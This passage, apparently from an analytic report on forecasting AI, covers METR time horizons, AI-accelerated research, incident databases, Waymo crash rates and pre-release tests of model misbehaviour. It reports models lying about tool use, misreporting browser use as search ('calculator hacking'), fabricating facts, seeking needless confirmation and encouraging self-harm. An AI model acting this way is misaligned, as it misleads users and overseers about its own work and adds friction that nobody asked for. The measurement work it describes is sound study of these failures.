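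The choice of shape therefore has to come from arguments about how AI develops. Cotra argues for faster-than-exponential growth because long projects break up into parts more easily than short ones, so an agent that reliably completes 80-hour tasks might make steady progress on projects of almost any size. A colleague suggested measuring how long a task would take a large team rather than one person. Counting the mentions of a horse in *Anna Karenina* might take one person ten hours, but 300 people could each read a few pages and finish in minutes. If team time is the better measure of difficulty, horizons measured in solo hours should start to grow faster. The argument about reinforcement learning budgets is a reason to expect a slowdown instead.

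### Forecasting a benchmark in one step or two

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, compared six ways to predict the benchmark scores of the best models. Each method starts from either release date or training compute. A one-step method goes straight to the score along an S-curve:

score = σ(a × input + b)

A two-step method first predicts a general measure of ability and then converts it into a score:

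ability = c × input + d

score = σ(e × ability + f)

Pimpale and colleagues tried two measures of ability. *PC-1* is the weighted combination of benchmark scores that captures the most variation between models. *Elo* is a rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one.

The backtest split 38 models into four groups by release date. It fitted each method to the oldest group to predict the second, then to the two oldest to predict the third, and finally to the three oldest to predict the fourth. The table gives the typical error, in percentage points, for the best models on six benchmarks.

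| Method | From release date | From training compute |
|---|---|---|
| One step | 12.5 | 11.9 |
| Two steps, through Elo | 9.5 | 19.7 |
| Two steps, through PC-1 | 8.2 | 10.5 |

The two best methods both start from release date, even though date was the worst single predictor when the test covered all models (14.6 points). Weak and strong models come out in the same month, so it is hard to predict how capable an arbitrary model is from its release date. The best model available at a given date is easier to predict. Few models in each group were at the frontier, so chance could account for some of the differences in the table.

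Pimpale and colleagues then forecast scores on SWE-bench Verified for January 2026. They used Elo because it was available for almost every leading model. They made a separate forecast for each level of *elicitation*, the effort that goes into the tools and prompts around a model. They predicted 54% with their own simple setup and 87% with the best public setups. (A summary elsewhere in the paper gives 55% and 85%.) Elicitation matters a lot on this benchmark, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% with the simple setup and 62.2% with the best public one.

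Anthropic reported 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, so the high forecast was about 4 to 6 points too high. That error is smaller than the typical error in the backtest, and much smaller than the 19-point error from assuming no change from 62.2%. Anthropic used its own setup, so its result is not a fair test of the low forecast. The high forecast was also easier to get right than a forecast of time horizons, because a score near the top of a benchmark can rise only to 100%, while a time horizon has no upper limit.

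### When AI speeds up AI research

Extending a trend from past models also requires assuming that developers will keep improving models in the same way. METR examined this assumption at Anthropic between August and October 2026. Its main result, quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, was that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

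Few people expected so large a change. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, according to thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. thezvi adds that the acceleration is clear only when the data include Anthropic's unreleased models. Data from public models alone could also fit a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview followed by growth at the old rate. Outsiders who fit trends to public releases may therefore notice a change in pace months late.

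METR estimates that about 80% of the current acceleration comes from the use of AI in research, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), though METR calls this number very uncertain. It also warns that the index covers tasks whose results are easy to check, which could exaggerate the real improvement. Growth from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make a return to normal look like acceleration. Readers cannot weigh most of the evidence that METR found most informative because Anthropic redacted it, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

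The industry-wide trend shows less change. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report, says OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with Epoch AI's figure of 14 points a year since late 2024. The doubling time of 3.6 months is also close to the 3.5 months Cotra calculated for 2025 alone. Naam points out in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that part of Anthropic's rapid growth came from catching up with the frontier. A forecaster should not apply the factor of 1.9 to other developers without evidence from them.

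### From benchmarks to research work

Naam mainly argues that even a correct forecast of METR's horizons overstates what AI can do in practice. Using data OpenAI and Google published on their own staff's use of AI, Naam estimates an 80% horizon of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Converting capability scores into METR horizons gives roughly 6 hours for Google and 9 hours for OpenAI, which are 41 and 33 times as long. For the original *AI 2027* scenario, a widely read forecast of very fast progress, the gap is more than a hundredfold.

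Naam also argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict. Google has published data for only one period, so its data cannot show whether the gap is growing.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, a post from November 2026, contains enough data for a rough check. It reports the share of research tasks that agents completed without help in each of two ranges of estimated human completion time. The lower half of the table comes from drawing METR's success curve through those two shares, placing each range at its midpoint on a logarithmic scale.

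| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% | |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% | |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 min | 2 h 13 min | 5 months |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 min | 16 min | 19 months |

At 50% success, OpenAI's agents improved at a pace fairly close to METR's trend, but at 80% they barely improved. Agents became much better at long tasks, which raised the 50% horizon, but the curve also became flatter, which held the 80% horizon down. The 80% values are less certain because they lie far outside the two ranges. Still, Naam's conclusion about growth depends heavily on the choice of 80%.

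Whether the gap stays constant or grows matters more for forecasts than its size today. A factor of 33 is about five doublings. If horizons in real work also doubled every 3.6 months, they would stay about 18 months behind the benchmark. If they doubled every 5 months, the gap would double about every 13 months, and a forecast from METR's trend would get steadily worse.

### Do the measures define length and success alike?

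METR and the companies mean different things by a task's length. METR's times mostly reflect how long a task takes people who are new to it, while OpenAI estimates how much human work its own researchers' assignments would require. Naam estimates that specialists are up to ten times faster than METR's testers, which could shrink a 33-fold gap to about threefold.

The result also depends on Naam's conversion from capability scores, which applies the five-point rule to the 80% horizon, and that horizon has lagged behind the 50% one. If the tenfold ratio between the two for Opus 4.6 also holds for GPT-6 Astra, a 50% horizon of 40 hours corresponds to an 80% horizon of four hours, not nine. Four hours is 15 times OpenAI's 16 minutes before any allowance for faster specialists, and 1.5 times with the full tenfold allowance. The full allowance is the most favourable case for METR's trend, but nobody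 has timed specialists on both sets of tasks to check it.

Success is even harder to compare. METR scores most attempts by a fixed rule, while a researcher's request may be ambiguous or impossible to fulfil. Suppose 10% of requests at every length are impossible. An agent must then complete 89% of the possible requests to succeed on 80% of all requests. If β, the steepness of METR's success curve, is 1, the impossible requests halve the agent's 80% horizon, even though the agent is no less capable. Naam's 16-minute figure already includes a correction for such requests and for faulty tools.

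Other differences make the benchmarks overstate how well models do real work. According to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026), software maintainers rejected half of the AI-written changes that had passed SWE-bench's automated tests, because of poor code quality or broken conventions. If they rejected half of the passing changes at every task length, the share they accepted could never exceed 50%, so there would be no 80% horizon for acceptable work, however long the horizon for passing the tests. OpenAI's success rates may have a milder form of the same problem, since TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* notes that apparently finished assignments can contain mistakes that need substantial correction.

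The definition of an 80% horizon is in dispute even for METR's own tasks. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* separates the length at which a model solves a task of average difficulty 80% of the time from the length at which it solves a randomly chosen task 80% of the time. Very hard tasks lower the second value. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the reanalysis gives 21 minutes for an average task and 0.8 minutes for a random one, while METR's published figure is about 15 minutes.

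Commenters from METR replied that its curve already includes the easy and hard tasks of each length, so its published horizons are close to those for a random task. A statistician who works with METR also calculated horizons for a random task, but separated tasks with timed human attempts from those with estimated times, and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. An 80% horizon can therefore vary by more than a factor of ten depending on how the analyst treats variation in difficulty. The reanalysis puts the best models of early 2026 at about 6 minutes for a random task from METR's suite, shorter than Naam's estimate for real work at OpenAI.

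The set of tasks also differs. METR's suite stays fixed between updates, whereas OpenAI's data cover whatever tasks its researchers delegate each month. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that changes in delegation may explain part of the improvement. In OpenAI's data, agents succeeded at 79% of assignments to monitor training runs but only 25% of assignments to write code for running and serving models. If researchers split their requests equally between the two, the overall success rate would be 52%. If they made four monitoring requests for every coding request, it would rise to 68% even if the models had not improved. If researchers instead gave better agents harder work, the success rate could understate the improvement.

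### Work that needs judgement

Even with identical definitions, the trend might not carry over to tasks whose results are hard to check. METR's November update included some tasks of this kind. Models had to design evaluations, none of which proved useful. They also had to score philosophical arguments, and Newsroom America reports that they did worse than people. Drawing on MIT Technology Review, it attributes the difference to training, saying that reinforcement learning works best when a computer can verify the answer, as in coding and mathematics, and is harder to apply to a decision such as which research direction to pursue.

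Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed METR's move towards open-ended tasks and was not surprised by the results, but said a fuller understanding would need much more work. So far the judgement tasks show a level of performance but no trend, so a forecaster cannot tell from them whether models are improving slowly at such work or quickly from a low base.

Some real projects are no harder than a benchmark. Cotra notes that agents have written a web browser and a compiler, projects that would take a person weeks or months, though the results were imperfect. Both projects had unusually precise specifications. Cotra estimates that agents had time horizons of more than a hundred hours on this kind of work in early 2026, when METR's figure was 12 hours. How precisely a task can be specified may therefore matter as much as its length.

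Claims about real work often omit the success rate. OpenAI's September post *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had built an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In October, OpenAI's agents completed only 35% of four- to eight-hour tasks without help. Both statements can be true, because a system that can do a three-day task may not do so reliably.

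Agents can also be valuable on tasks much longer than those they finish alone. In an internal OpenAI poll reported by Infobae, 27 of 28 researchers preferred working with the newest internal model to working with a mid-career engineer who used a model from 2024. Forecasting how long agents can work unaided is therefore not the same as forecasting how much they will speed up research.

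## How well do early incident reports predict later incident rates?

The number of publicly reported AI incidents is a poor guide to how often a system will later cause harm. Media reports about self-driving cars correlated only weakly with the collisions in mandatory records. Early rates are much more useful when operators must report every crash and also publish their mileage. The taxi company Waymo had an injury crash rate about a fifth lower over its first 7 million driverless miles than over the next 213 million.

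### A rising count and a falling rate

The expected number of reports in any period is a product:

expected reports = rate × exposure × probability of being reported

The number of incidents can therefore rise while the rate falls. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) estimated that conversations in which Americans sought a chatbot's support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm grew from about 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025. They estimated that the number in which the chatbot encouraged self-harm, or failed to discourage it, grew from 2.4 million to 4 million, so the rate fell from 60% to 33%.

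Over the same two years, matching entries in the AI Incident Database rose from 2 to 12. If the estimates are right, the number of entries per harmful conversation must have risen 3.6 times:

6 = 0.56 × 3 × 3.6

A forecaster who saw only the sixfold rise in entries might conclude that chatbots had become much more dangerous, even though the average conversation had become safer.

The estimates are rough. Mengesha and colleagues applied OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT to all chatbots. Allowing for errors of up to a factor of 2 in harm and 1.5 in exposure, they estimated a 59% probability that the rate fell as use rose and a 10% probability that it rose with use. The remaining 31% covers cases too close to classify as either.

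Annual totals also don't show how fast the rate changed within a year. Mengesha and colleagues assume that 60% of the relevant responses were harmful until July 2025, but 8% from October. If use stayed at December's level for a full year, there would be about 19 million relevant conversations, and at the 8% rate 1.5 million of them would be harmful. Extending the growth from 2024 to 2025 instead gives 6.7 million harmful conversations for 2026, over four times as many.

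Researchers can study the mix of incidents without exposure data such as miles driven. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the types of crashes that driverless and human-driven cars have. This method cannot forecast a rate, because the mix would stay the same if every type of crash became twice as common per mile.

### Media reports against mandatory ones

California offers a rare chance to check an incident database against better records. Companies that test self-driving cars there must report each collision to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) within ten days, and their mileage once a year. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, compared the monthly number of collisions with the monthly number of self-driving incidents in the AI Incident Database from January 2019 to February 2025. (They give the overlap as 85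 months, though these dates span 74.)

The correlation between the two series was 0.123, so one accounts for about 1.5% of the variance in the other. If the 85 months were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.09 to 0.33. The highest correlation at any lag up to six months was 0.199, which was not statistically significant and, as the largest of 13 values, was probably inflated by chance.

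That best match paired collisions with database incidents two months later. An early indicator has to change before the outcome it predicts, but the news coverage followed the collisions, if the two were related at all.

Abraham and colleagues also sorted each month into one of six phases, such as "rapid expansion", according to the level and recent trend of the count. The two sources agreed in 15.3% of months, when chance alone would produce 9.7%. Cohen's κ, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was

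κ = (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.062

The method guaranteed disagreement in 46 of the 85 months, because the database had no incidents in those months and the DMV had at least one collision in every month. But the phases also differed in 26 of the other 39.

The worst forecasting failure came in October 2023, when the operator Cruise suspended its service after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. Cruise's collisions fell from between six and eight a month to nearly zero. But average risk in the AI Incident Database was higher over the next six months than before, because the suspension attracted so much coverage. A forecaster relying on the database would have expected more collisions, even though the second-largest source of them had almost disappeared.

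Still, a correlation of 0.123 makes the database look somewhat worse than it is. The database never has more than four incidents a month, and even an unbiased sample of collisions that small would be noisy. If California averaged 10 collisions a month, with a standard deviation of 5, and each had a 6% chance of entering the database, the expected correlation would be only about 0.36. The two sources also cover different events, since the database includes crashes outside California and incidents involving Tesla's driver-assistance software and a navigation app that directed drivers towards wildfires. And Abraham and colleagues correlated counts with counts, which doesn't directly test how well reports predict a rate per mile.

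### Correcting for delay, exposure and attention

Abraham and colleagues apply three corrections to the raw counts. Each addresses a real problem, but each needs information that incident databases rarely contain.

The correction for delay estimates how many recent incidents have yet to appear. If only 20% of a month's incidents are usually in the database by this point, two reports imply about ten incidents. But dividing by 0.2 multiplies the random error by five, giving the estimate a standard deviation of about seven incidents. The size of the correction depends on the type of incident. Self-driving incidents took an average of 170 days to be reported, while the median for deepfake incidents since 2021 was one day.

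Abraham and colleagues corrected for exposure by dividing 39 self-driving incidents by 23.4 million miles, which gives 1.67 incidents per million miles. The incidents came from several states but the miles only from California, so the true rate is probably lower. Over the four years studied, the raw count was flat and the rate fell by 0.023 per million miles each month. They take this as a sign that the incidents are due to more driving rather than more risk per mile. However, a decline this large could easily arise by chance (p = 0.274).

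The third correction uses Google searches as a measure of public attention. For deepfakes, a one-standard-deviation increase in searches was associated with 88% more incidents, though this too could be chance (p = 0.121). Searches may also rise because deepfakes are doing more harm. If so, the correction removes some of the signal the forecaster wants.

The deepfake case shows that risk estimates depend heavily on how exposure is measured. Nobody knows how many deepfakes people make, so Abraham and colleagues counted the stars (public bookmarks) that programmers had given eight deepfake tools on the code-sharing site GitHub, halving each star's weight every 24 months. Their adjusted risk rose sharply in March 2022, about a year before the raw incident count surged. They found this rise by analysing the whole series afterwards, but it would have been a useful early warning if it had been available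 at the time.

From February to September 2025 the database added 13.2 deepfake incidents a month, the highest level yet, while the adjusted risk fell back to about its long-run average. The drop may have occurred because deepfake tools became less harmful per use or because stars grew faster than use, and Abraham and colleagues don't settle which.

They also forecast the number of deepfake incidents over the following 12 months, using three standard methods on the same data.

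| Method | Incidents per month | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process, which tends back to the average | 2.6 | 0 to 6 |
| ARIMA, which projects from recent values and errors | 8.8 | 5 to 12 |
| Prophet, which extends the trend | 16.4 | 12 to 21 |

The highest forecast is six times the lowest, and their intervals do not overlap. As with the curves fitted to METR's time horizons, each interval leaves out the uncertainty about which method is right. The interval for self-driving cars ran from −0.9 to 2.5 incidents a month, so it included negative counts, which are impossible.

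Abraham and colleagues conclude that experts should interpret the data instead of relying on a statistical model alone. From the self-driving reports, they identified Waymo's first incident in California in 2016, Cruise's expansion in 2022 and its withdrawal in 2023 as the main changes in risk. But they already knew this history, so the exercise did not test whether they could have predicted these changes. In a fair test, experts would forecast next year's collisions from this year's reports.

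### One incident or many?

An incident count also depends on what is treated as a single incident. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists this among the field's unsolved questions. If the same failure recurs, or one model harms many people, a database might create one entry or thousands.

The number of database entries about self-harm can be far below or far above the number of cases. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that the 2 database entries for 2024 describe 2 cases of harm, while the 12 for 2025 describe between 10,014 and 110,025. Nearly all of the increase comes from two entries about large groups of users or chatbots. The OECD's incident monitor, by contrast, often lists one event several times. It had 77 matching entries for 2025, but three individual cases remained after Mengesha and colleagues removed duplicates and general articles.

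Splitting one event into several entries makes a count look more precise than it is. If 30 entries describe 30 independent events, the random error in the count has a standard deviation of about √30, or 5.5. If they describe 10 independent events with three entries each, the standard deviation is about 3 × √10, or 9.5. Merging every recurrence of a fault into a single entry means the database counts the kinds of failure people have found, and that number can level off while the harm continues to grow.

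When the editors of an incident database change their rules, the result can look like a change in risk. Before fitting a trend, a forecaster should choose one unit, such as people harmed or separate events, and recount the old entries in that unit.

### Waymo's first seven million miles

Crash data from driverless taxis avoid most of these problems. Since 2021, the federal road safety agency has required American operators to report any crash that causes injury or property damage. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data to Human Benchmarks*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2023) analysed Waymo's first 7.14 million miles without a human driver, up to October 2023. They all work for Waymo, but the crash reports are public. Waymo's online safety data now cover 220.6 million miles, up to March 2026.

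In the table, the counts for 7.14 and 220.6 million miles are the published rates multiplied by the miles. The intervals assume that crashes occur independently at a constant rate, so their number follows a *Poisson distribution*.

| Type of crash | Driverless miles | Crashes | Rate per million miles | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reportable to police | First 1 million | 2 | 2.0 | 0.24 to 7.2 |
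| Reported to police | First 7.14 million | 15 | 2.1 | 1.2 to 3.5 |
| Any injury | First 7.14 million | 4 | 0.56 | 0.15 to 1.4 |
| Any injury | All 220.6 million | 156 | 0.71 | 0.60 to 0.83 |
| Serious injury or death | All 220.6 million | 3 | 0.014 | 0.003 to 0.04 |

The early injury rate predicts about 120 injury crashes over the next 213.5 million miles. The actual number was about 152. Assuming that Waymo's cars would crash as often as human drivers, at Kusano and colleagues' benchmark of 2.80 injury crashes per million miles, would have given a forecast of about 600. The early rate was much more accurate, but it was based on only four crashes, so its interval alone gave a range of 33 to 306.

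### What changed between the two rates

Both injury rates come from the same federal reports and use broadly the same definition, and the human benchmarks leave out freeways. But the early miles were driven in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles, while the later total also includes Austin and, as Waymo (2026) announced in June, Atlanta. Injury crashes range from 0.57 per million miles in Phoenix to 0.93 in Atlanta. If a fleet went from driving 80% of its miles in Phoenix and 20% in Los Angeles to an equal split, its rate would rise from 0.64 to 0.74, even if the cars were as safe as before in both cities.

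The human benchmark for injury crashes also rose, from 2.80 to 3.91 per million miles, partly because Waymo now gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. Waymo's reduction relative to human drivers changed only from 80% to 82%. A forecast that this percentage would stay the same would look almost perfect, even though both Waymo's own rate and the benchmark rose.

Less serious crashes are harder to follow. Since June 2025, Waymo's website has focused on serious injuries, airbag deployments and crashes with any reported injury, according to its release notes (Waymo, 2025). Waymo still offers data on police-reported crashes as a download.

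For minor crashes, the measured rate can depend more on the reporting threshold than on the driver. Kusano and colleagues list three rates for human drivers in San Francisco. The rate from police records is 5.86 crashes per million miles. Adjusting for unreported crashes and including property damage raises it to 10.49, while a study that fitted ride-hailing cars with cameras and sensors found 64.9. If a company reports every scrape, comparing its crash rate with the police figure would be very unfair to the company.

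An early rate of insurance claims can predict later claims, but not later injuries. Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, cites two bodily-injury claims against Waymo in 25.3 million miles, or 0.08 per million. That is about a ninth of the rate of injury crashes, because many injury crashes do not lead to a claim against Waymo.

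### Rare and serious harm

Serious crashes are too rare for a fleet's early miles to show much about their rate. Human drivers have about 0.23 serious crashes per million miles on the streets where Waymo operates, so a fleet with the same rate would have about a one-in-five chance of covering 7.14 million miles without one. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020), which covered 6.1 million miles with trained operators on board, reported having enough data to detect only moderate or large differences in the less severe events.

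Forecasters could try to predict serious crashes from minor ones, which are more common. The human benchmarks have one serious crash for every 17 injury crashes. That ratio would give nine serious crashes for Waymo's 156 injury crashes, three times the actual number. Waymo's cars seem to avoid severe crashes even better than mild ones, although its count of serious crashes could rise if police reports it has not yet obtained show more serious injuries. Another system could just as well show the opposite pattern, with few minor failures and a disproportionate number of severe ones.

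Waymo's experience also may not apply to other companies. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared early crash rates in San Francisco, which ranged from 14.1 to 63.9 per million miles across human and automated driving. Waymo's rate was below the human benchmark and Cruise's was well above it. Cruise then left the market, so today's long records come from an operator whose early results were good enough for it to continue. Early rates may look more stable than they are because regulators and companies tend to stop the fleets that do badly.

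### A forecast from two crashes

Suppose a new driverless fleet has two crashes in its first million miles. The observed rate is 2 per million miles, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 7.2. If the true rate were 0.24, the chance of two or more crashes in that distance would be only 2.5%, and if it were 7.2, the chance of two or fewer would also be 2.5%.

The forecaster can narrow this range with a prior. Suppose it is worth four crashes in one million miles, close to the US average of 4.1 police-reported crashes for human drivers on similar roads. Adding the prior to the observed data gives

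(2 + 4) crashes / (1 + 1) million miles = 3 per million

The result is a weighted average of the observed rate and the prior rate. Actuaries, who have used such averages for decades to set insurance prices, write the weight on the observed rate as

Z = w / (w + K)

where w is the observed exposure and K is the exposure that the prior is worth. Here both are one million miles, so Z is 0.5.

This shrinkage adjusts counts in the same way that regression calibration adjusts capability scores. Under the prior, true rates have a variance of 4 between fleets, and a count over one million miles has an average error variance of 4. The reliability ratio is therefore 4 / (4 + 4), or 0.5, the same as Z.

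For the next ten million miles the forecast is 10 × 3, or 30 crashes. Its variance has two parts:

30 + 10² × 6 / 2² = 180

The first 30 is the random variation that would remain even if the forecaster knew the true rate. The other 150 comes from uncertainty about the rate, whose variance is 6 / 2², or 1.5. The standard deviation is √180, or about 13, and a 95% prediction interval runs from about 9 to 61 crashes. With more miles, the prior has less influence and the forecast becomes more precise. The table shows this for a fleet that continues to have two crashes per million miles.

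| Miles observed | Crashes | Weight on observed rate | Forecast for next 10 million miles | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 21 |
| 1 million | 2 | 0.50 | 30 | 13 |
| 5 million | 10 | 0.83 | 23 | 8 |
| 20 million | 40 | 0.95 | 21 | 6 |

The example closely resembles Waymo's early record. Waymo (2023) counted two police-reportable collisions in its first million driverless miles. The method above predicts about 18 crashes over the following 6.14 million miles, with a standard deviation of 9, while the observed rate alone predicts 12. The actual number was about 13, if police-reportable and police-reported crashes are similar enough to compare. Shrinkage made this forecast slightly worse because Waymo's cars were safer than the prior assumed. Across many fleets, shrinkage improves forecasts on average if the prior describes those fleets well.

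Jang applied the same principle to 648 Waymo crashes in four cities over 116 million miles. Combining each city's record with the others predicted crashes much better than using each city's record alone. The cities' own records got weights of only 0.12 to 0.46, because a city's record should get less weight when cities differ little. If true rates vary by about 10% between cities, a city needs around 100 crashes before its own record gets half the weight.

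Jang also warns that each software release can change the risk abruptly, so crashes under an old version may be a poor guide to crashes under the new one. If the next release could raise or lower the crash rate by about 30%, with no change on average, the forecast for ten million miles would still be 30 crashes, but its standard deviation would rise from 13 to about 17. A much longer record of the old version would not remove that added uncertainty.

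## Do tests before release predict how often a deployed model misbehaves?

Replaying real conversations with a new model typically predicts its rates of common misbehaviour to within a factor of about 1.5. However, OpenAI forecast only one model's rates without seeing the results, and the previous model's rates were just as close to the actual ones. Tests built from deliberately difficult prompts predict these rates less accurately. Forecasts of very rare failures rely on extrapolation, which researchers have tested only in simulations.

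The indicator here is the share of test responses in which the model misbehaves, and the outcome is the same share in real use.

### What a clean test rules out

If a model fails each test independently with probability p, it passes all n tests with probability (1 − p)^n, which is 5% when p is about 3/n. A model with no failures in 10,000 tests could therefore still have a failure rate of about 0.03%, or about 30,000 failures in 100 million conversations. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) gives the equivalent figure for 100,000 samples, about 0.003%.

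The true rate may be far lower, or zero. But to show with the same confidence that it is below one in ten million, a developer would need about 30 million tests without a failure. This calculation assumes that the tests are a random sample of real use.

### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure the share of attempts at a query that produce the unwanted behaviour, which they call the query's *elicitation probability*. This gives more information than a single pass or fail because a model's answers vary between attempts. If a tester tries each query only once, a query that the model refuses 999 times in 1,000 will usually look the same as one that it always refuses.

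They then extrapolate from the queries with the highest probabilities. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n reaches. The forecast assumes that, for large n,

−ln Q(n) = A × n^(−s)

where A and s are constants. Equivalently, −ln(−ln Q) rises in a straight line with ln n. Jones and colleagues fit that line to the ten riskiest queries in the test and extend it to the number of queries expected after release.

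To simplify, suppose we fit the line to only two points. One query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 0.01%, and one in 1,000 has at least 0.1%. Then −ln Q is 9.2 at n = 100 and 6.9 at n = 1,000, so each tenfold increase in n multiplies −ln Q by 0.75. The last column shows the results if the second measurement were 0.2% instead.

| One query in | Forecast from 0.01% and 0.1% | Forecast from 0.01% and 0.2% |
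|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.56% | 1.5% |
| 100,000 | 2.1% | 5.9% |
| 1 million | 5.4% | 15% |

The assumption about the tail comes from extreme value theory. For a wide range of distributions, the distribution of a large sample's maximum tends towards one of three shapes, and Jones and colleagues assume it is the Gumbel distribution. The theory does not guarantee that the Gumbel distribution is right for a given behaviour, or that a test of 1,000 queries reaches far enough into the tail for the line to be straight.

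A developer may care about both the riskiest single query and the chance of at least one failure across all queries. That chance is 1 minus the product of (1 − pᵢ) over all queries, where pᵢ is the probability that query i elicits a failure. If 100,000 queries each have a 1 in 100,000 probability of eliciting a failure, the chance of at least one failure is 63%.

To test their forecasts, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological topics. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk of the riskiest query among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. Across all sample sizes, the average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been far off. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of about 250. Underestimating the risk is the more dangerous mistake because it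 makes a model look safe, and the simpler method did this 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the tail method.

Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which takes little compute but is not quite what a developer wants to know. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers and checked them for useful information. The method's forecasts were off by an average factor of only 1.5, and it correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the riskiest query would succeed in more than half of attempts.

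However, Jones and colleagues never extrapolated by more than a factor of 1,000, and going from 10,000 tests to 100 million conversations is a factor of 10,000. They also drew the test queries and the "deployment" queries from the same source, whereas real users change what they ask. The method also gives no prediction interval.

*Importance sampling* is another way to measure rare failures. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) makes an unsafe version of the model, samples answers from it, and weights each answer by how likely the original model is to give it compared with the unsafe version. If the unsafe version gives harmful answers to a query 10% of the time, and the original is on average 1/10,000 as likely to give those answers, the estimated rate is 0.001%. This method finds rare answers to a known query, but the developer still has to know which queries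 people will send.

### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI tests its models on queries that users have already sent, rather than inventing new ones. Williams, Raymond and Carroll described these "production evaluations" in a December 2025 post. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the evaluations in that research could predict whether a behaviour's real rate would rise very significantly.

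Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tested the approach on a larger scale in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations, removed identifying information, and cut each one off after a user's message. The new model then wrote the next reply. A grading model labelled each reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as lying about tool use, and the share of replies with each label was the forecast. After release, the same grader labelled real replies from the new model.

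OpenAI's announcement, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), describes a study of about 1.3 million conversations. Across three releases (GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4), predicted and actual rates of misbehavior had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. The announcement gives a median error of a factor of 1.5, with the largest errors roughly ten times as big.

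As with time horizons, a high correlation is easier to achieve than a useful forecast, because some misbehaviours are a hundred times as common as others and mostly stay that way from one model to the next. The table compares the GPT-5.4 forecasts for six of the 20 behaviours with the no-change baseline, which uses the actual rates for GPT-5.2. All rates are per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 actual | GPT-5.4 forecast | GPT-5.4 actual | Forecast error | No-change error |
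|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.04× | 3.2× |
| Seeking needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 | 1.3× | 2.6× |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6× | 2.2× |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 | 1.7× | 1.1× |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5× | 1.2× |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21× | 3.2× |

Across all 20 behaviours, the median error calculated from the published rates is about 1.5 for both the simulation's forecasts and a prediction of no change. The simulation was closer on 11 behaviours. On the scoring rule that Williams and colleagues had chosen in advance, it did slightly worse on average than predicting no change, though the difference could easily be due to chance.

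Williams and colleagues emphasise the behaviours whose real rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5, which are the changes a developer most needs to know about. The simulation was more accurate than a forecast of no change in 8 of 11 such cases. Across the three releases, it also predicted the direction of these changes correctly 84% of the time. But nobody can identify these behaviours before the release, and a forecast of no change is bound to do badly on behaviours chosen because their rates changed. The simulation's success with lying about tools is more impressive, because it predicted a threefold rise almost exactly.

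OpenAI's announcement describes the GPT-5.4 forecasts as pre-registered, which is only partly true of the ones in the table. Williams and colleagues registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release, then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, the day before they first looked at the real rates. The revised forecasts were therefore made without knowledge of the results, but too late to inform the release. The March forecasts did not clearly beat either a forecast of no change or one based on OpenAI's older tests.

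### Why calculator hacking was missed

In *calculator hacking*, the model uses its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was that the rate of this behavior would fall, but it tripled.

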